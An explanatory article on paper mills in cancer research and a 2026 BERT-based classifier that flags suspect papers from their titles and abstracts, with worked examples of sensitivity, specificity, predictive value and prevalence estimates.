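# Generative AI and the detection of paper-mill cancer research

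## What paper mills are and why cancer research attracts them

A paper mill is a business that produces research manuscripts, often with invented data or images, and sells them to researchers who need publications. Some sell whole manuscripts, and others sell places on the author list. Cancer research is among their main targets, especially laboratory work on the genes and molecules that drive tumours.

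In January 2026, a French and Australian team published a detector that searches for paper-mill papers by their wording. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained it on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as paper-mill products. They then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers, and it flagged 261,245. A flag means that a paper's title and abstract resemble those of the retracted papers, but it does not establish fraud. Most of the retracted papers appeared between 2013 and 2023, and ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, so the detector learned mainly how mills used to write. Generative AI now lets mills write differently. Whether the detector can still catch their papers depends first on how mills work and why they wrote to a pattern.

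### What a mill sells, and who buys

In the 1970s, "paper mill" meant a firm that sold essays and theses to students, according to *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* (Byrne, Park and colleagues, 2022). Mills that serve researchers reportedly sell manuscripts, author slots, and datasets for clients to insert into their own papers. They also reportedly submit the same manuscript to several journals at once, give journals contact details for fake peer reviewers, and cite their earlier products in later ones. Much of this rests on interviews, leaks and inference, since the trade is covert.

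Prices are easier to find because some mills advertise. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven businesses in seven countries. The median asking price for first place in an article's author list was $788. Fifth place cost $420, and the most expensive place cost $5,631. Some of the businesses also sold places on textbooks and patents. This is a convenience sample, and it probably contains little information about cancer manuscripts in particular, because only 21 of the advertisements mention PubMed or MEDLINE, the standard indexes of medical research.

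To check whether papers advertised for sale were published, Abalkina (2021), in *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill*, searched for the titles in 1,009 offers from International Publisher, a Moscow company. At least 434 published papers matched the offers on details such as the year, the number of authors and the journal's country. The company charged between 180 and 5,000 euros for an authorship slot, depending on the author's position and the journal's standing. It usually commissioned a manuscript only after selling some of the slots. Pirelli (2026), in *Opening Pandora's box*, used a similar method on engineering conferences and found 2,062 published papers that sellers had offered on social media.

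Most buyers need publications for their careers but lack the time, training or equipment to produce them. Abalkina traces the demand in Russia to government targets of 2012, after which universities made papers in international journals a condition of contracts and promotion. *Authorship-for-Sale* (Dominy, 2026) adds visa applications and entry to medical school as motives. In cancer research, the buyer is often a hospital doctor. Byrne and colleagues found 204 cancer papers whose retraction notices mentioned a paper mill, an undisclosed third party or a sale. All 204 came from China, and 186 came from hospitals, where doctors may face publication quotas even though they spend their working hours treating patients.

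One survey suggests that such help has become common. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, cite a 2022 and 2023 survey of medical residents in southwest China, in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, letting other people write their papers, or writing papers for others. The question covers favours between colleagues as well as purchases from a mill, so the figure can't be used as an estimate of how many residents buy from mills.

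### One template, many papers

A mill makes money by producing plausible manuscripts quickly and cheaply, and the simplest way to do that is to reuse an existing one. In 2017 Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher in Sydney who later co-authored the 2026 study, and the computer scientist Cyril Labbé described a set of strikingly similar papers. Each reported the effects of silencing a single human gene in cancer cells, and much of the content other than the gene was the same from paper to paper.

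An invented example shows the principle. Many papers of this kind concern microRNAs, short molecules that turn genes down. A template for the title and abstract might run:

> MICRORNA slows the growth of TUMOUR cells by targeting GENE. The role of MICRORNA in TUMOUR remains unclear. Raising the level of MICRORNA slowed cell growth and lowered the level of GENE. MICRORNA may offer a new target for treating TUMOUR.

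A paper mill can fill a template with miR-A, gastric cancer and gene 1 to make one paper, then swap in miR-B, bone cancer and gene 2 to make another for a different client and journal. Ten microRNAs, ten tumour types and ten genes give 1,000 combinations, and each looks like a new result to a reader who has not seen the others.

The sentences between the slots make a mill's papers easier to detect. Adrian Barnett of Queensland University of Technology, the senior statistician on the 2026 study, said in a release from QUT (2026) that mills are most likely "relying on boilerplate templates", which a language model can detect. However, Byrne and colleagues cited some evidence in 2022, before ChatGPT, that mills switch topics and templates once somebody notices them.

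### Why molecular cancer research is exposed

Studies of one gene, or a handful, are easy to fake because they produce small sets of numbers and images that a person could invent with basic text and image software. Byrne and colleagues contrast this with research on the whole genome, where fabricating a convincing dataset takes about as much effort as collecting a real one. A genuine single-gene study needs funding, ethical approval and often years of laboratory work, and a mill can skip all of it. *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences* (Park, West and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the fraudulent version could be quicker and cheaper "by orders of magnitude", which is a plausible judgement rather than a measurement.

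Cancer research also offers paper mills a large supply of topics. Humans have roughly 40,000 genes, counting those that do not code for proteins, and researchers have paid most of them little attention. The fact that nobody has studied a particular gene in liver cancer can pass as a reason to study it. Each gene can also be studied in many types of cancer, because the same few techniques and questions about how cells grow and spread suit almost any tumour.

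Reviewers are the remaining safeguard, and there are too few of them. Manuscripts on human genes arrive faster than qualified people can read them, and few specialists know a little-studied gene well enough to spot an implausible result. Singer (2025) points out in *Confronting the inevitable* that the imbalance is growing, because text-generating AI pushes the effort of producing a fake towards zero while peer review takes as much effort as ever.

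Retraction rates fit this account. Richardson and colleagues compared six neighbouring fields of RNA biology and found that the rate was around 0.1% for the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9 but peaked at about 4% for microRNAs in cancer and for long non-coding RNAs, another class of molecule that regulates genes. Journals issued corrections to between 1.5% and 2.5% of papers in all six fields, which suggests that readers checked the literature about equally. The comparison is rough, because authors often correct their own honest mistakes and similar correction rates therefore do not show that people looked equally hard for fraud. In *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, a blog post on the study, Richardson (2025) concedes that the search for mill products is better developed in some disciplines, but still concludes that mills prefer fields where they can mix new elements into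 formulaic templates.

Fake papers harm the people who take them seriously. *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent Academic Research*, an investigation republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes one case. Frank Cackowski and Steven Zielske at Wayne State University in Detroit ran experiments based on a 2018 paper that linked a molecule called SNHG1 to a process they were studying in prostate cancer. They found no link. Zielske then noticed that two graphs, supposedly from different cell lines, were identical, and in 2020 he reported this anonymously on PubPeer, a website where anyone can raise concerns about published papers. The journal retracted the paper for falsified material or data. Byrne had closed her own cancer laboratory in 2017, after fake papers began to fill the literature on genes she had studied for two decades.

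### How large the problem is

Most counts of paper-mill articles start from retractions, the notices by which journals withdraw papers. Retraction Watch, a non-profit that reports on retractions, maintains the main database, and its staff review every entry by hand (Retraction Watch, 2023). Crossref, which registers scholarly publications, acquired the data in 2023 and made them free. Much of the research on mills draws on this database and on PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published papers, but both record only problems that somebody has noticed.

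The largest clean-up so far took place at Hindawi, an open-access publisher that the American company Wiley bought in 2021. Mills had infiltrated its special issues, the themed collections that guest editors often run. According to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023), Hindawi retracted over 8,000 articles in 2023, more than all publishers together had retracted in any earlier year. Wiley estimated the lost revenue at $35–40 million for the financial year and dropped the Hindawi name. Hindawi's retractions later passed 11,300, and Wiley closed 19 journals.

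Estimates of how many mill papers remain in circulation disagree. The usual figure for biology and medicine, 3%, comes from a 2023 estimate by Adam Day, whose London company Clear Skies sells tools for spotting fake papers. Day put the share across all fields at up to 2% of the work published in 2022, and thought the share in cancer research might be well above 3%. Journals now retract about two papers in every 1,000 a year for any reason, according to a researcher quoted in Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026). *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* (Byrne, Abalkina and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 2% to 46% of the manuscripts journals receive come from mills.

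The main source on the growth of paper mills is still a 2025 study by Richardson and colleagues, who pooled lists from many experts into a corpus of 32,786 suspected mill papers. They found that the yearly number of these papers doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted papers and every 15 years for all scientific papers. On those trends, they expect journals to retract only about one in four mill papers. However, more people have been looking for mill papers, and the researchers acknowledge that a rise in detection could produce a spurious trend.

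The same team thinks the true number of mill products may be 100 times the number it identified (The New York Times, 2025). Across the whole corpus, that would mean more than three million papers. Scancar and colleagues quote an estimate of 400,000 over twenty years. These figures differ so widely that it seems safest to say only that mill papers far outnumber retractions, by an unknown margin.

Some paper-mill studies are cited outside the research literature. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to one suspected mill, a supposed neuroscience network. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited these papers.

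### Models that sort text and models that write it

Generative language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, produce new text in response to a request. Other language models serve as classifiers, which give a text a score, such as the probability that it belongs with one group of examples rather than another. The 2026 detector is a classifier that uses BERT, a language model from 2018. Developers can train BERT to sort text, but it does not write papers.

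Barnett calls the result a "scientific spam filter". The comparison is fair, and both tools have the same limitation. A spam filter compares a message with earlier spam but cannot check whether its claims are true. Similarly, a classifier that reads titles and abstracts can only measure how closely the wording resembles its examples, and cannot check the laboratory work.

A detector misses some mill papers and flags some genuine ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of mill papers it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of genuine papers it doesn't flag. An editor with a flagged manuscript needs the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged papers that really come from mills.

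Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 papers from each of two invented fields. Mills wrote 100 of the papers in the first field and 20 in the second. The table shows the results.

| | 100 mill papers in 1,000 | 20 mill papers in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mill papers flagged | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
| Genuine papers flagged | 90 of 900 | 98 of 980 |
| All flagged papers | 170 | 114 |
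| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but nearly half of its flags are right in the first field and about one in seven in the second, because mill papers are rarer there. A test set of papers with known labels is enough to measure sensitivity and specificity. Calculating the positive predictive value also requires knowing how common mill papers are in the literature, and nobody knows this for cancer research.

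## How the 2026 classifier reads a title and abstract

Scancar and colleagues limited the 2026 classifier to titles and abstracts because PubMed offers these free for millions of papers, while many full texts are behind paywalls.

### Choosing the cancer papers

In March 2025 the team downloaded all of PubMed, more than 38 million papers. They dropped papers whose abstracts were missing, cut short, unpunctuated or not in English, because a language model might pick up on those quirks. They also dropped abstracts of unusual length, which left 24.8 million papers. Limiting the dates to 1999–2024 and removing duplicates left 20.2 million, and keeping only ordinary journal articles left 17.4 million. The team excluded reviews and clinical trials because they expect mills to use a different template for each kind of paper, which would require separate models.

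The BMJ paper gives the length limits as 250 and 4,000 tokens (the words, word fragments and punctuation marks that a language model divides text into), but the limits were probably in characters. The team followed the procedure in *The landscape of biomedical research* (González-Márquez, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), which mapped 21 million biomedical abstracts by similarity and set the same two limits in "symbols". Many ordinary abstracts have fewer than 250 tokens, so a 250-token minimum would have removed far more than the 1% or less that the BMJ paper reports.

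From the 17.4 million, the team kept every paper whose title or abstract contained at least one of 39 keywords, such as "carcinoma", "chemotherapy" and "tumour". A keyword could match inside a longer word, so "sarcoma" also caught "osteosarcoma". This left 2,647,471 papers from 11,632 journals. The team accepts that some are not about cancer. For example, a study of tumour necrosis factor in arthritis could be included because the molecule's name contains "tumour".

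### Mill papers and control papers

Training a classifier requires labelled examples of both paper-mill and genuine papers. The mill papers came from the Retraction Watch database, which held 64,457 entries in June 2025. Of the retracted papers that were also in PubMed, 5,657 were tagged "Paper Mill", and 2,270 of those matched the cancer collection. Excluding 68 papers whose original text had been replaced by the retraction notice left 2,202 for training. The evidence that these papers came from mills varies in strength, because Retraction Watch staff assign the tag based on the publisher's notice, and publishers have no common standard for investigating fraud.

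Identifying genuine papers was harder, since nobody can certify thousands of them. A random sample of cancer research would have included some undetected mill papers, and the classifier would have learned to treat their wording as typical of genuine papers. The team instead took 2,202 control papers from sources where they expected few mill papers.

| Source of control papers | Number |
|---|---|
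| Swedish, Finnish and Norwegian institutions, chosen at random | About a third |
| Four elite journals, authors from other countries, chosen at random | About a third |
| The most cited cancer papers from Taiwan | 600 |
| Chinese institutions, in the same four elite journals | 101 |

The four journals were *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*. Retraction Watch listed no paper-mill retractions from the three Nordic countries, and only one from Taiwan among the cancer papers. The Taiwanese and Chinese papers were included because most of the retracted mill papers have authors at Chinese institutions. Without genuine papers by Chinese-speaking authors, a classifier could score well just by recognising how such authors tend to write English.

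The team looked up every control paper on PubPeer and removed any with a reported problem. They still describe the controls as "proxies for quality research, not verified genuine papers".

### Training BERT on single sentences

The two sets together contained 4,404 papers, which the team divided into three groups, each half mill papers and half controls. They used 70% (3,082 papers) to train the classifier and 17.5% (771) to choose the training settings over 150 trials. They tested the finished classifier on the remaining 12.5% (551), which they had not used in either step.

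BERT's developers at Google first trained it on a large body of text by hiding some of the words and having it predict each one from the words on either side. This gave it a general grasp of English, stored in about 110 million adjustable numbers. Scancar and colleagues then *fine-tuned* BERT, which means they continued its training on a narrower task. They added a small output layer that turns BERT's internal representation of a sentence into a probability, and trained the whole model on their labelled examples. Whenever the output was wrong, the training procedure adjusted the numbers slightly to reduce the error. A few thousand papers can be enough for fine-tuning because BERT doesn't have to learn grammar and vocabulary from scratch.

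The team also tried five related models, including BioBERT and PubMedBERT, both trained on biomedical text, and two that accept longer passages. They chose plain BERT because it performed well and needed relatively little computing power.

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so a long abstract would lose its last sentences, which usually hold the conclusion. To avoid this, the team split each title and abstract into sentences and trained BERT on one sentence at a time.

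Each sentence took the label of the paper it came from, even though a mill paper contains many sentences that any honest author might write. "Gastric cancer is a leading cause of death" will appear in both sets, sometimes labelled as mill and sometimes as control. These contradictory labels move the score towards the middle, and only wording that is more common in one set than in the other raises or lowers it.

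The 2026 classifier scores each sentence separately, so it can't detect how sentences fit together, such as whether an abstract's conclusion follows from its results. A conclusion that doesn't follow might be a sign of a mill paper, because mill papers often lack coherence between sections, according to earlier studies cited in the BMJ paper. The team tested a second statistical model that took account of the order of the sentence scores, but it worked no better than a simple average.

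### From sentence scores to a flag

To score a new paper, the classifier gives each sentence a probability between 0 and 1 that it belongs with the mill papers. The paper's score is the average:

> score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of sentences, and each p is the probability for one sentence. The table shows the calculation for a text of ten sentences, counting the title as the first. Both the text and the probabilities are invented.

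| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| miR-A slows the growth of gastric cancer cells by targeting gene 1. | 0.95 |
| Gastric cancer is a leading cause of cancer death. | 0.55 |
| The role of miR-A in gastric cancer remains unclear. | 0.90 |
| We measured miR-A in 60 pairs of tumour and normal tissue. | 0.70 |
| The level of miR-A was lower in the tumours. | 0.80 |
| Raising the level of miR-A slowed cell growth. | 0.92 |
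| Further tests showed that miR-A binds to gene 1. | 0.88 |
| Restoring gene 1 reversed the effect. | 0.85 |
| Two patients had received chemotherapy before surgery. | 0.15 |
| miR-A may offer a new target for treating gastric cancer. | 0.90 |
| **Total** | **7.60** |
| **Average** | **0.76** |

The classifier flags a paper if its average score passes a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, also invented, it would flag this one. The unusual detail about chemotherapy lowers the average, but not enough to change the result, because all ten sentences have equal weight and no single one can move the average by more than 0.1. Changing several sentences can move it further. If somebody reworded the title, the sixth sentence and the last one so that each scored 0.40, the total would fall to 6.03 and the average to 0.60, and the classifier would not flag the paper.

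A threshold of 0.50 would also catch the reworded version, but it would flag more genuine papers. Scancar and colleagues set their threshold to favour specificity, accepting more missed mill papers in return for fewer false alarms. This is sensible given the size of the literature. If most of the 2.6 million papers are genuine, each one-point drop in specificity adds about 25,000 wrong flags, and each wrong flag casts suspicion on researchers who may have done nothing wrong.

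### How it performed on papers with known labels

The team validated the classifier internally on the 551 papers they had set aside, and externally on 3,094 suspected mill papers from lists that image-integrity experts had compiled online, along with 3,100 new controls.

| | Internal validation | External validation |
|---|---|---|
| Mill papers flagged (sensitivity) | 239 of 276 (87%) | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) |
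| Control papers left unflagged (specificity) | 263 of 275 (96%) | 3,073 of 3,100 (99%) |
| All papers sorted correctly (accuracy) | 502 of 551 (91%) | 5,771 of 6,194 (93%) |

The 91% figure is the classifier's overall accuracy on a test set that was half mill papers and half controls, so it also counts the honest papers that the classifier correctly left unflagged. The classifier caught 87% of the mill papers and missed about one in eight. People often misread the 91% as the share of mill papers caught; QUT's press release, for instance, says the model "correctly identified suspicious papers" 91% of the time.

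Accuracy also depends on the proportion of mill papers in the test set. If that proportion were a tenth instead of half, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of about 95%, but a tool that flagged nothing would score 90%. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore better figures to quote than accuracy.

The external validation is more persuasive than the internal one. In the internal validation, the team kept all of a paper's sentences in the same group, so the classifier was never trained on sentences from a test paper. However, two papers built from one template could still end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set, so a good result might partly come from recognising familiar templates. The experts behind the external lists had found evidence of manipulated images, which is unrelated to the wording of an abstract, so it is reassuring that sensitivity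 was the same there. The lists may still contain papers from the same mills, and some from no mill, since researchers can manipulate images themselves.

Specificity rose from 96% in the internal validation to 99% in the external one, but the external controls were probably easier to tell apart from mill papers. They came only from Nordic institutions and the four elite journals, whereas over a quarter of the internal controls were Taiwanese papers. The internal figure is also based on only 12 errors among 275 papers, so three more would have lowered it by a percentage point. The team calculated no confidence intervals for either validation.

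Across both tests, the classifier wrongly flagged 39 control papers and missed 433 mill papers, as expected from the choice of threshold. It did worse on older papers. Those from 2014 and 2015 made up a quarter of the misses but only 8% of the validation papers.

All of these figures depend on the choice of controls. The typical mill paper in the training set is about a microRNA or similar molecule, often in lung cancer. A paper in *Cell* or a Norwegian study is likely to differ from it in subject and scope, as well as in being genuine, and the classifier could use any of those differences.

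Fletcher and Stevenson (2025) set a harder test in *Predicting retracted research*. They paired each retracted article with an unretracted one from the same journal and year, and trained several models to tell them apart. BERT reached an accuracy of 61%, where guessing would give 50%, and the best model reached 68%. The gap between 61% and 91% does not measure the effect of the controls alone, because Fletcher and Stevenson also covered all fields and all reasons for retraction, including honest mistakes, and retrained only the last layers of BERT. Matched controls are also imperfect, because a journal that has published one mill paper may well have published others that nobody has caught. Even so, the 2026 classifier would probably do worse at separating mill papers from honest but unremarkable work on the same subjects, which is the distinction an editor most often needs.

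### A test on papers with wrong reagents

Scancar and colleagues also ran the classifier on 873 cancer papers in which earlier studies had found a different kind of problem. Experiments on single genes use short strands of DNA or RNA, and a strand's sequence determines which gene it acts on. Some papers print a sequence that does not match the gene they name. Others report experiments on cell lines, the stocks of cells that laboratories grow and share, whose identity nobody can verify. A mill that writes about experiments it never ran could easily make such errors, and almost no reader would notice them by eye.

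| Papers tested | Flagged |
|---|---|
| 567 with wrongly identified sequences, from Park and colleagues' 2022 study | 425 (75%) |
| 193 with problematic cell lines | 130 (67%) |
| 113 with sequence or cell-line problems, from the journals *Molecular Cancer* and *Oncogene* | 75 (66%) |
| All 873 | 630 (72%) |

The classifier flagged 72% of the 873 papers, and the team had expected it to flag most of them. None of the papers had appeared in training or validation, and the classifier received no information about the errors. The 72% does not measure the classifier's sensitivity, because honest laboratories also mix up reagents and nobody knows how many of these papers came from mills.

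The test would mean more with a comparison group of papers on the same genes, from the same journals and years, whose sequences were correct. Many of the papers with wrong sequences cover topics that mills favour, and the classifier might flag a large share of any papers on those topics, even those with correct reagents. Of the 712 problematic papers in the 2022 study *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, 436 came from *Oncology Reports*, a Spandidos journal. The 2026 classifier flags 38% of all Spandidos cancer papers, so on this rough comparison it flagged the papers with wrong sequences about twice as often as the publisher's cancer papers in general. That suggests a real link between the wording and the errors, but it is a weaker result than the 75% flag rate might imply.

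### What the classifier responds to

The classifier can't show which features of a text produced its score. Its training adjusted millions of numbers, none of which stands for a particular phrase or habit of style. Scancar and colleagues infer from its performance that it detects templates, but they accept that regional writing styles, specialist terms and research topics may contribute.

Other studies make templates a plausible explanation. On González-Márquez and colleagues' map, retracted papers cluster in research on cancer drugs, marker genes and microRNAs. In one small region, journals had retracted 45 of the 422 papers. The researchers picked 25 of the others at random and found that they had similar structures and figures, and titles that followed one pattern, "MicroRNA-X does Y by targeting Z in osteosarcoma". *Analyzing the Evolution of Scientific Misconduct* (Bless, Waldis and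 colleagues, 2025), which the BMJ paper also cites, found that retracted papers repeat words more often and use a narrower vocabulary. Neither study can establish which of these patterns the 2026 classifier uses.

An older screening method, which searches text for specific phrases, does let readers see the evidence. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) described papers that replace standard scientific terms with odd synonyms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence" or "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise". They suspected that authors had used automatic rewriting or translation software, which swaps words one by one. In May 2021 they searched the full text of the literature for 30 such phrases, and the computing journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches.

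Their approach became part of an online tool. According to *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (2022), a list of 276 tortured phrases had by then turned up 1,694 papers. Users add new phrases and judge the results. Anyone can read a flagged phrase and decide whether it is nonsense, which is impossible with a BERT score. But the method finds only clumsy rewriting, so it misses templates written in ordinary scientific English.

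Adam Day of Clear Skies developed the Papermill Alarm, the closest forerunner of the 2026 classifier. It also checks whether a paper's title and abstract resemble known mill articles in style, Chemistry World reported. Day ran it on the titles in PubMed and found that 1% of the papers closely resembled mill products, according to Library Learning Space (2022). In a later blog post, Day wrote that the tool had detected signals in 98.9% of a year's retractions at Hindawi. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the tool's specificity, since a tool that flagged every paper would reach 100%.

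*Pub-Guard-LLM* (Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system that predicts whether a biomedical paper will be retracted for any reason and writes an explanation. The system is a fine-tuned generative language model with 8 billion parameters. It uses the paper's title and abstract, the authors' citation records, the standing of their institutions and the journal's ranking. The researchers tested it on a general set of papers and on papers about four cancers that they had kept out of training. It averaged an F1 score of 76.2, compared with 66.9 for the best BERT-type model. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right.

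Much of that lead seems to come from the reputation of authors, institutions and journals rather than from the text of the papers. Without the added data on them, Pub-Guard-LLM's score fell to 66.5. The researchers also checked 2,192 papers and found signs of bias against low-ranked journals in 46% of them. The 2026 classifier receives no information about authors or journals, so it can't penalise them directly, although wording may still hint at where a paper comes from.

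The written explanations do not solve the problem of hidden features either. Chen and colleagues produced training examples by having a larger language model argue for verdicts they already knew. For a retracted paper, they told it to make "a firm case" that the paper had issues and deserved retraction. Pub-Guard-LLM learned from these examples to write in the same way. Three doctors who tried the system found its explanations reliable. But an explanation can be clear and relevant without giving the actual basis for the prediction, so an editor who receives one still has to check the paper.

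## What 261,245 flags do and do not show

The 2026 classifier flagged 261,245 papers, or 9.87% of the cancer papers it screened. Scancar and colleagues reported a 95% confidence interval of 9.83% to 9.90% for that share. The interval covers only sampling error, which is very small for a set of 2.6 million papers, so its narrowness does not show that the flags are correct.

### Where the flags fall

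The flagged share varies greatly by country. The team assigned each paper to the country of its first author's institution.

| Country | Flagged papers | Share of the country's cancer papers |
|---|---|---|
| China | 177,907 | 36% |
| Iran | 6,801 | 20% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1,607 | 16% |
| Egypt | 2,229 | 15% |
| Pakistan | 883 | 13% |
| Malaysia | 870 | 13% |
| United States | 10,511 | 2% |

China produced 19% of the screened papers but 68% of the flagged ones. The classifier flagged only 3.9% of the rest of the collection. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on whether the classifier is right about Chinese papers. The table is also weak evidence of where the mills are, since they sell abroad. The Moscow company that Abalkina studied had customers in at least 39 countries.

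Among the 25 publishers with the most flags, Verduci Editore had the highest rate. The classifier flagged 67% of the cancer papers in its journal *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences*. *Medical Science Monitor*, from International Scientific Literature, was next at 45%, followed by E-Century Publishing at 44%. The rates at Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley were around 10%, but these three companies publish so much that they account for 108,376 flags, over 40% of the total, compared with 13% for the six publishers with the highest rates.

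The share of papers flagged was highest for gastric cancer (22%), bone cancer (21%) and liver cancer (20%). Most other types fell between 10% and 15%, with breast, skin, prostate and blood cancers lowest. Among research areas, laboratory biology, treatment, and diagnosis and prognosis all exceeded 10%, while epidemiology, supportive care and health policy stayed below 2%. This pattern fits the earlier account of why single-gene laboratory studies are easy to fake. But a classifier whose training examples of mill papers were mostly laboratory studies would be likely to produce the same pattern, whether or not its flags were right.

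The team reports these breakdowns separately, but they overlap. Gastric and liver cancer are common in China, so the high rates for those cancers may partly reflect the high rate for China. Scancar and colleagues accept this, but they also point to misidentified cell lines, of which 25% are gastric and 15% are liver. Some of these lines appear almost exclusively in papers from Chinese institutions. Mills may have settled on these cancers early and kept reusing the same templates.

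The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to over 15% by the early 2020s, and the yearly number of flags dipped slightly after 2022. Part of the rise may come from the classifier. It was trained mainly on papers published between 2013 and 2023, so it could easily miss older templates. For example, microRNAs in cancer were a common subject in the training papers, but research on them hardly existed in 1999.

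The classifier flagged 3,383 of 28,991 papers from 2022, or 11.7%, in the top 10% of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. That share is only slightly lower than in the literature as a whole.

*论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* (许, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, describes a later preprint in which the team ran the classifier on 33,159 papers from 20 high-impact journals in molecular cancer research. The classifier flagged 4,085 of them (12.3%), with at least one in every journal except *Nature Cancer*. Flagged papers received up to twice as many citations as the rest and tended to cite other suspect papers. Barnett says this is because mills cite their own earlier papers, so buyers get citations too. The team estimates that this may have raised one journal's two-year citation rate by 10% to 21% a year.

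The citation pattern is some evidence that the flags pick out something real, because the classifier receives no information about citations. But papers on the same popular molecule would cite one another even if all of them were genuine, and the classifier probably detects subject matter as well as templates.

Adam Day, whose company sells a competing tool, objected that earlier work had found false positives with the classifier and that nobody knows how much they affect the new results. Barnett replied that some of the 4,085 papers may be genuine, but that they would not change the overall trend in such a large sample. His reply is reasonable if the errors are random, but if the classifier makes more errors on some subjects or some countries' papers, a larger sample would not remove that bias.

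### How many of the flags are right

EMJ's *10% of Cancer Research May be Fake* shows how easily the share of papers flagged can be mistaken for a fraud rate, even though the article notes that flagged papers are not automatically fraudulent.

The classifier can flag a paper that did not come from a mill. Scancar and colleagues mention other kinds of misconduct, papers by honest researchers who took inspiration from mill papers, classifier errors, and original work that a mill later copied. In the last case, an honest researcher's abstract resembles the template because the mill based the template on it.

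The share of flags that are right, the positive predictive value (PPV), follows from Bayes' rule. Write π for the true share of mill papers in the literature, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity:

> PPV = (Se × π) / [Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)]

The numerator is the share of all papers that are mill products and are flagged. The denominator adds the share that are genuine but flagged by mistake, so it equals the share of all papers flagged.

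If mills wrote 10,000 of 100,000 papers, a classifier with the sensitivity and specificity from the internal validation (86.6% and 95.6%) would flag about 8,660 mill papers and 3,930 genuine ones. Its predictive value would be 69%, meaning that 69% of the 12,590 flagged papers would come from mills. The table repeats the calculation with the error rates from the external validation, and with a mill share of 3%, the usual estimate for biology and medicine.

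| True share of mill papers | PPV with internal error rates | PPV with external error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 38% | 76% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |

The two validations gave such different results because specificity differed. Sensitivity was 87% in both, but the classifier wrongly flagged 4.4% of the internal controls and only 0.9% of the external ones. The internal rate rests on so few errors that its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5% to 7.5%. At 10% prevalence, that range alone would allow a predictive value between 56% and 79%.

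The team reports a predictive value of about 0.7 at an assumed prevalence of 10%, and says that around 30% of flags would then be false. Some critics of the study get these numbers wrong, for example by saying that the team reported no predictive value.

Another criticism is that the false-positive rate is 9%. That figure probably comes from the classifier's 91% accuracy, which QUT also misread in its release. In the internal validation, the other 9% consisted of 37 mill papers that the classifier missed and only 12 genuine papers that it flagged. If the false-positive rate really were 9%, about nine in ten of the 261,245 flags would be wrong.

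### From flags to an estimate of mill papers

The predictive values above start from an assumed prevalence. It is also possible to work backwards from the flagged share, F, which consists of the mill papers caught plus the genuine papers wrongly flagged:

> F = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives a standard correction for imperfect tests, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

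> π = [F − (1 − Sp)] / [Se − (1 − Sp)]

With the internal error rates, this is (9.87 − 4.36) / (86.59 − 4.36), or 6.7%. With the external rates, it is (9.87 − 0.87) / (87.20 − 0.87), or 10.4%. The table shows what each estimate would mean for the 2.6 million papers, with counts rounded to the nearest thousand.

| | Internal error rates | External error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of mill papers | 6.7% | 10.4% |
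| Estimated number of mill papers | 177,000 | 276,000 |
| Flags that are right | 153,000 (59%) | 241,000 (92%) |
| Flags that are wrong | 108,000 | 21,000 |
| Mill papers missed | 24,000 | 35,000 |

The team's predictive value of 0.7 is slightly too high for their own data. If mills had written 10% of the papers and the internal error rates applied, the classifier should have flagged 12.6% of the literature. It flagged 9.87%, which fits a prevalence of 6.7% and a predictive value of 0.59.

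The true figure could be below 6.7% or above 10.4%. Both estimates assume that the error rates from the validation tests hold for the whole literature, and there are good reasons to doubt this.

The team measured the classifier's sensitivity on mill papers already caught by journals or by volunteers looking for manipulated images. Mills that escape notice may write differently. If the classifier catches only half of all mill papers, the estimated prevalence is 12% using the internal false-positive rate and 18% using the external one.

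The false-positive rate is a bigger worry, because the study's results show that no single rate fits every group of papers. If the classifier wrongly flagged 4.4% of genuine American papers, it would have flagged at least that share of all American papers, even if none came from paper mills, but it flagged only 2%. It also flagged only around 1% of papers from the early 2000s. The internal rate is therefore too high for these groups. It may be too low for others, such as honest but unremarkable studies of microRNAs in gastric cancer.

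A moderately higher false-positive rate would change the conclusion. If mills wrote 3% of cancer papers and the classifier wrongly flagged 7.5% of genuine ones, it would still have flagged 9.87% of all cancer papers, but only about a quarter of those flags would be right. A false-positive rate of 7.5% is at the very edge of what the internal validation allows. This scenario seems unlikely, given that cancer research is probably worse affected than the rest of medicine, but the validation tests can't exclude it.

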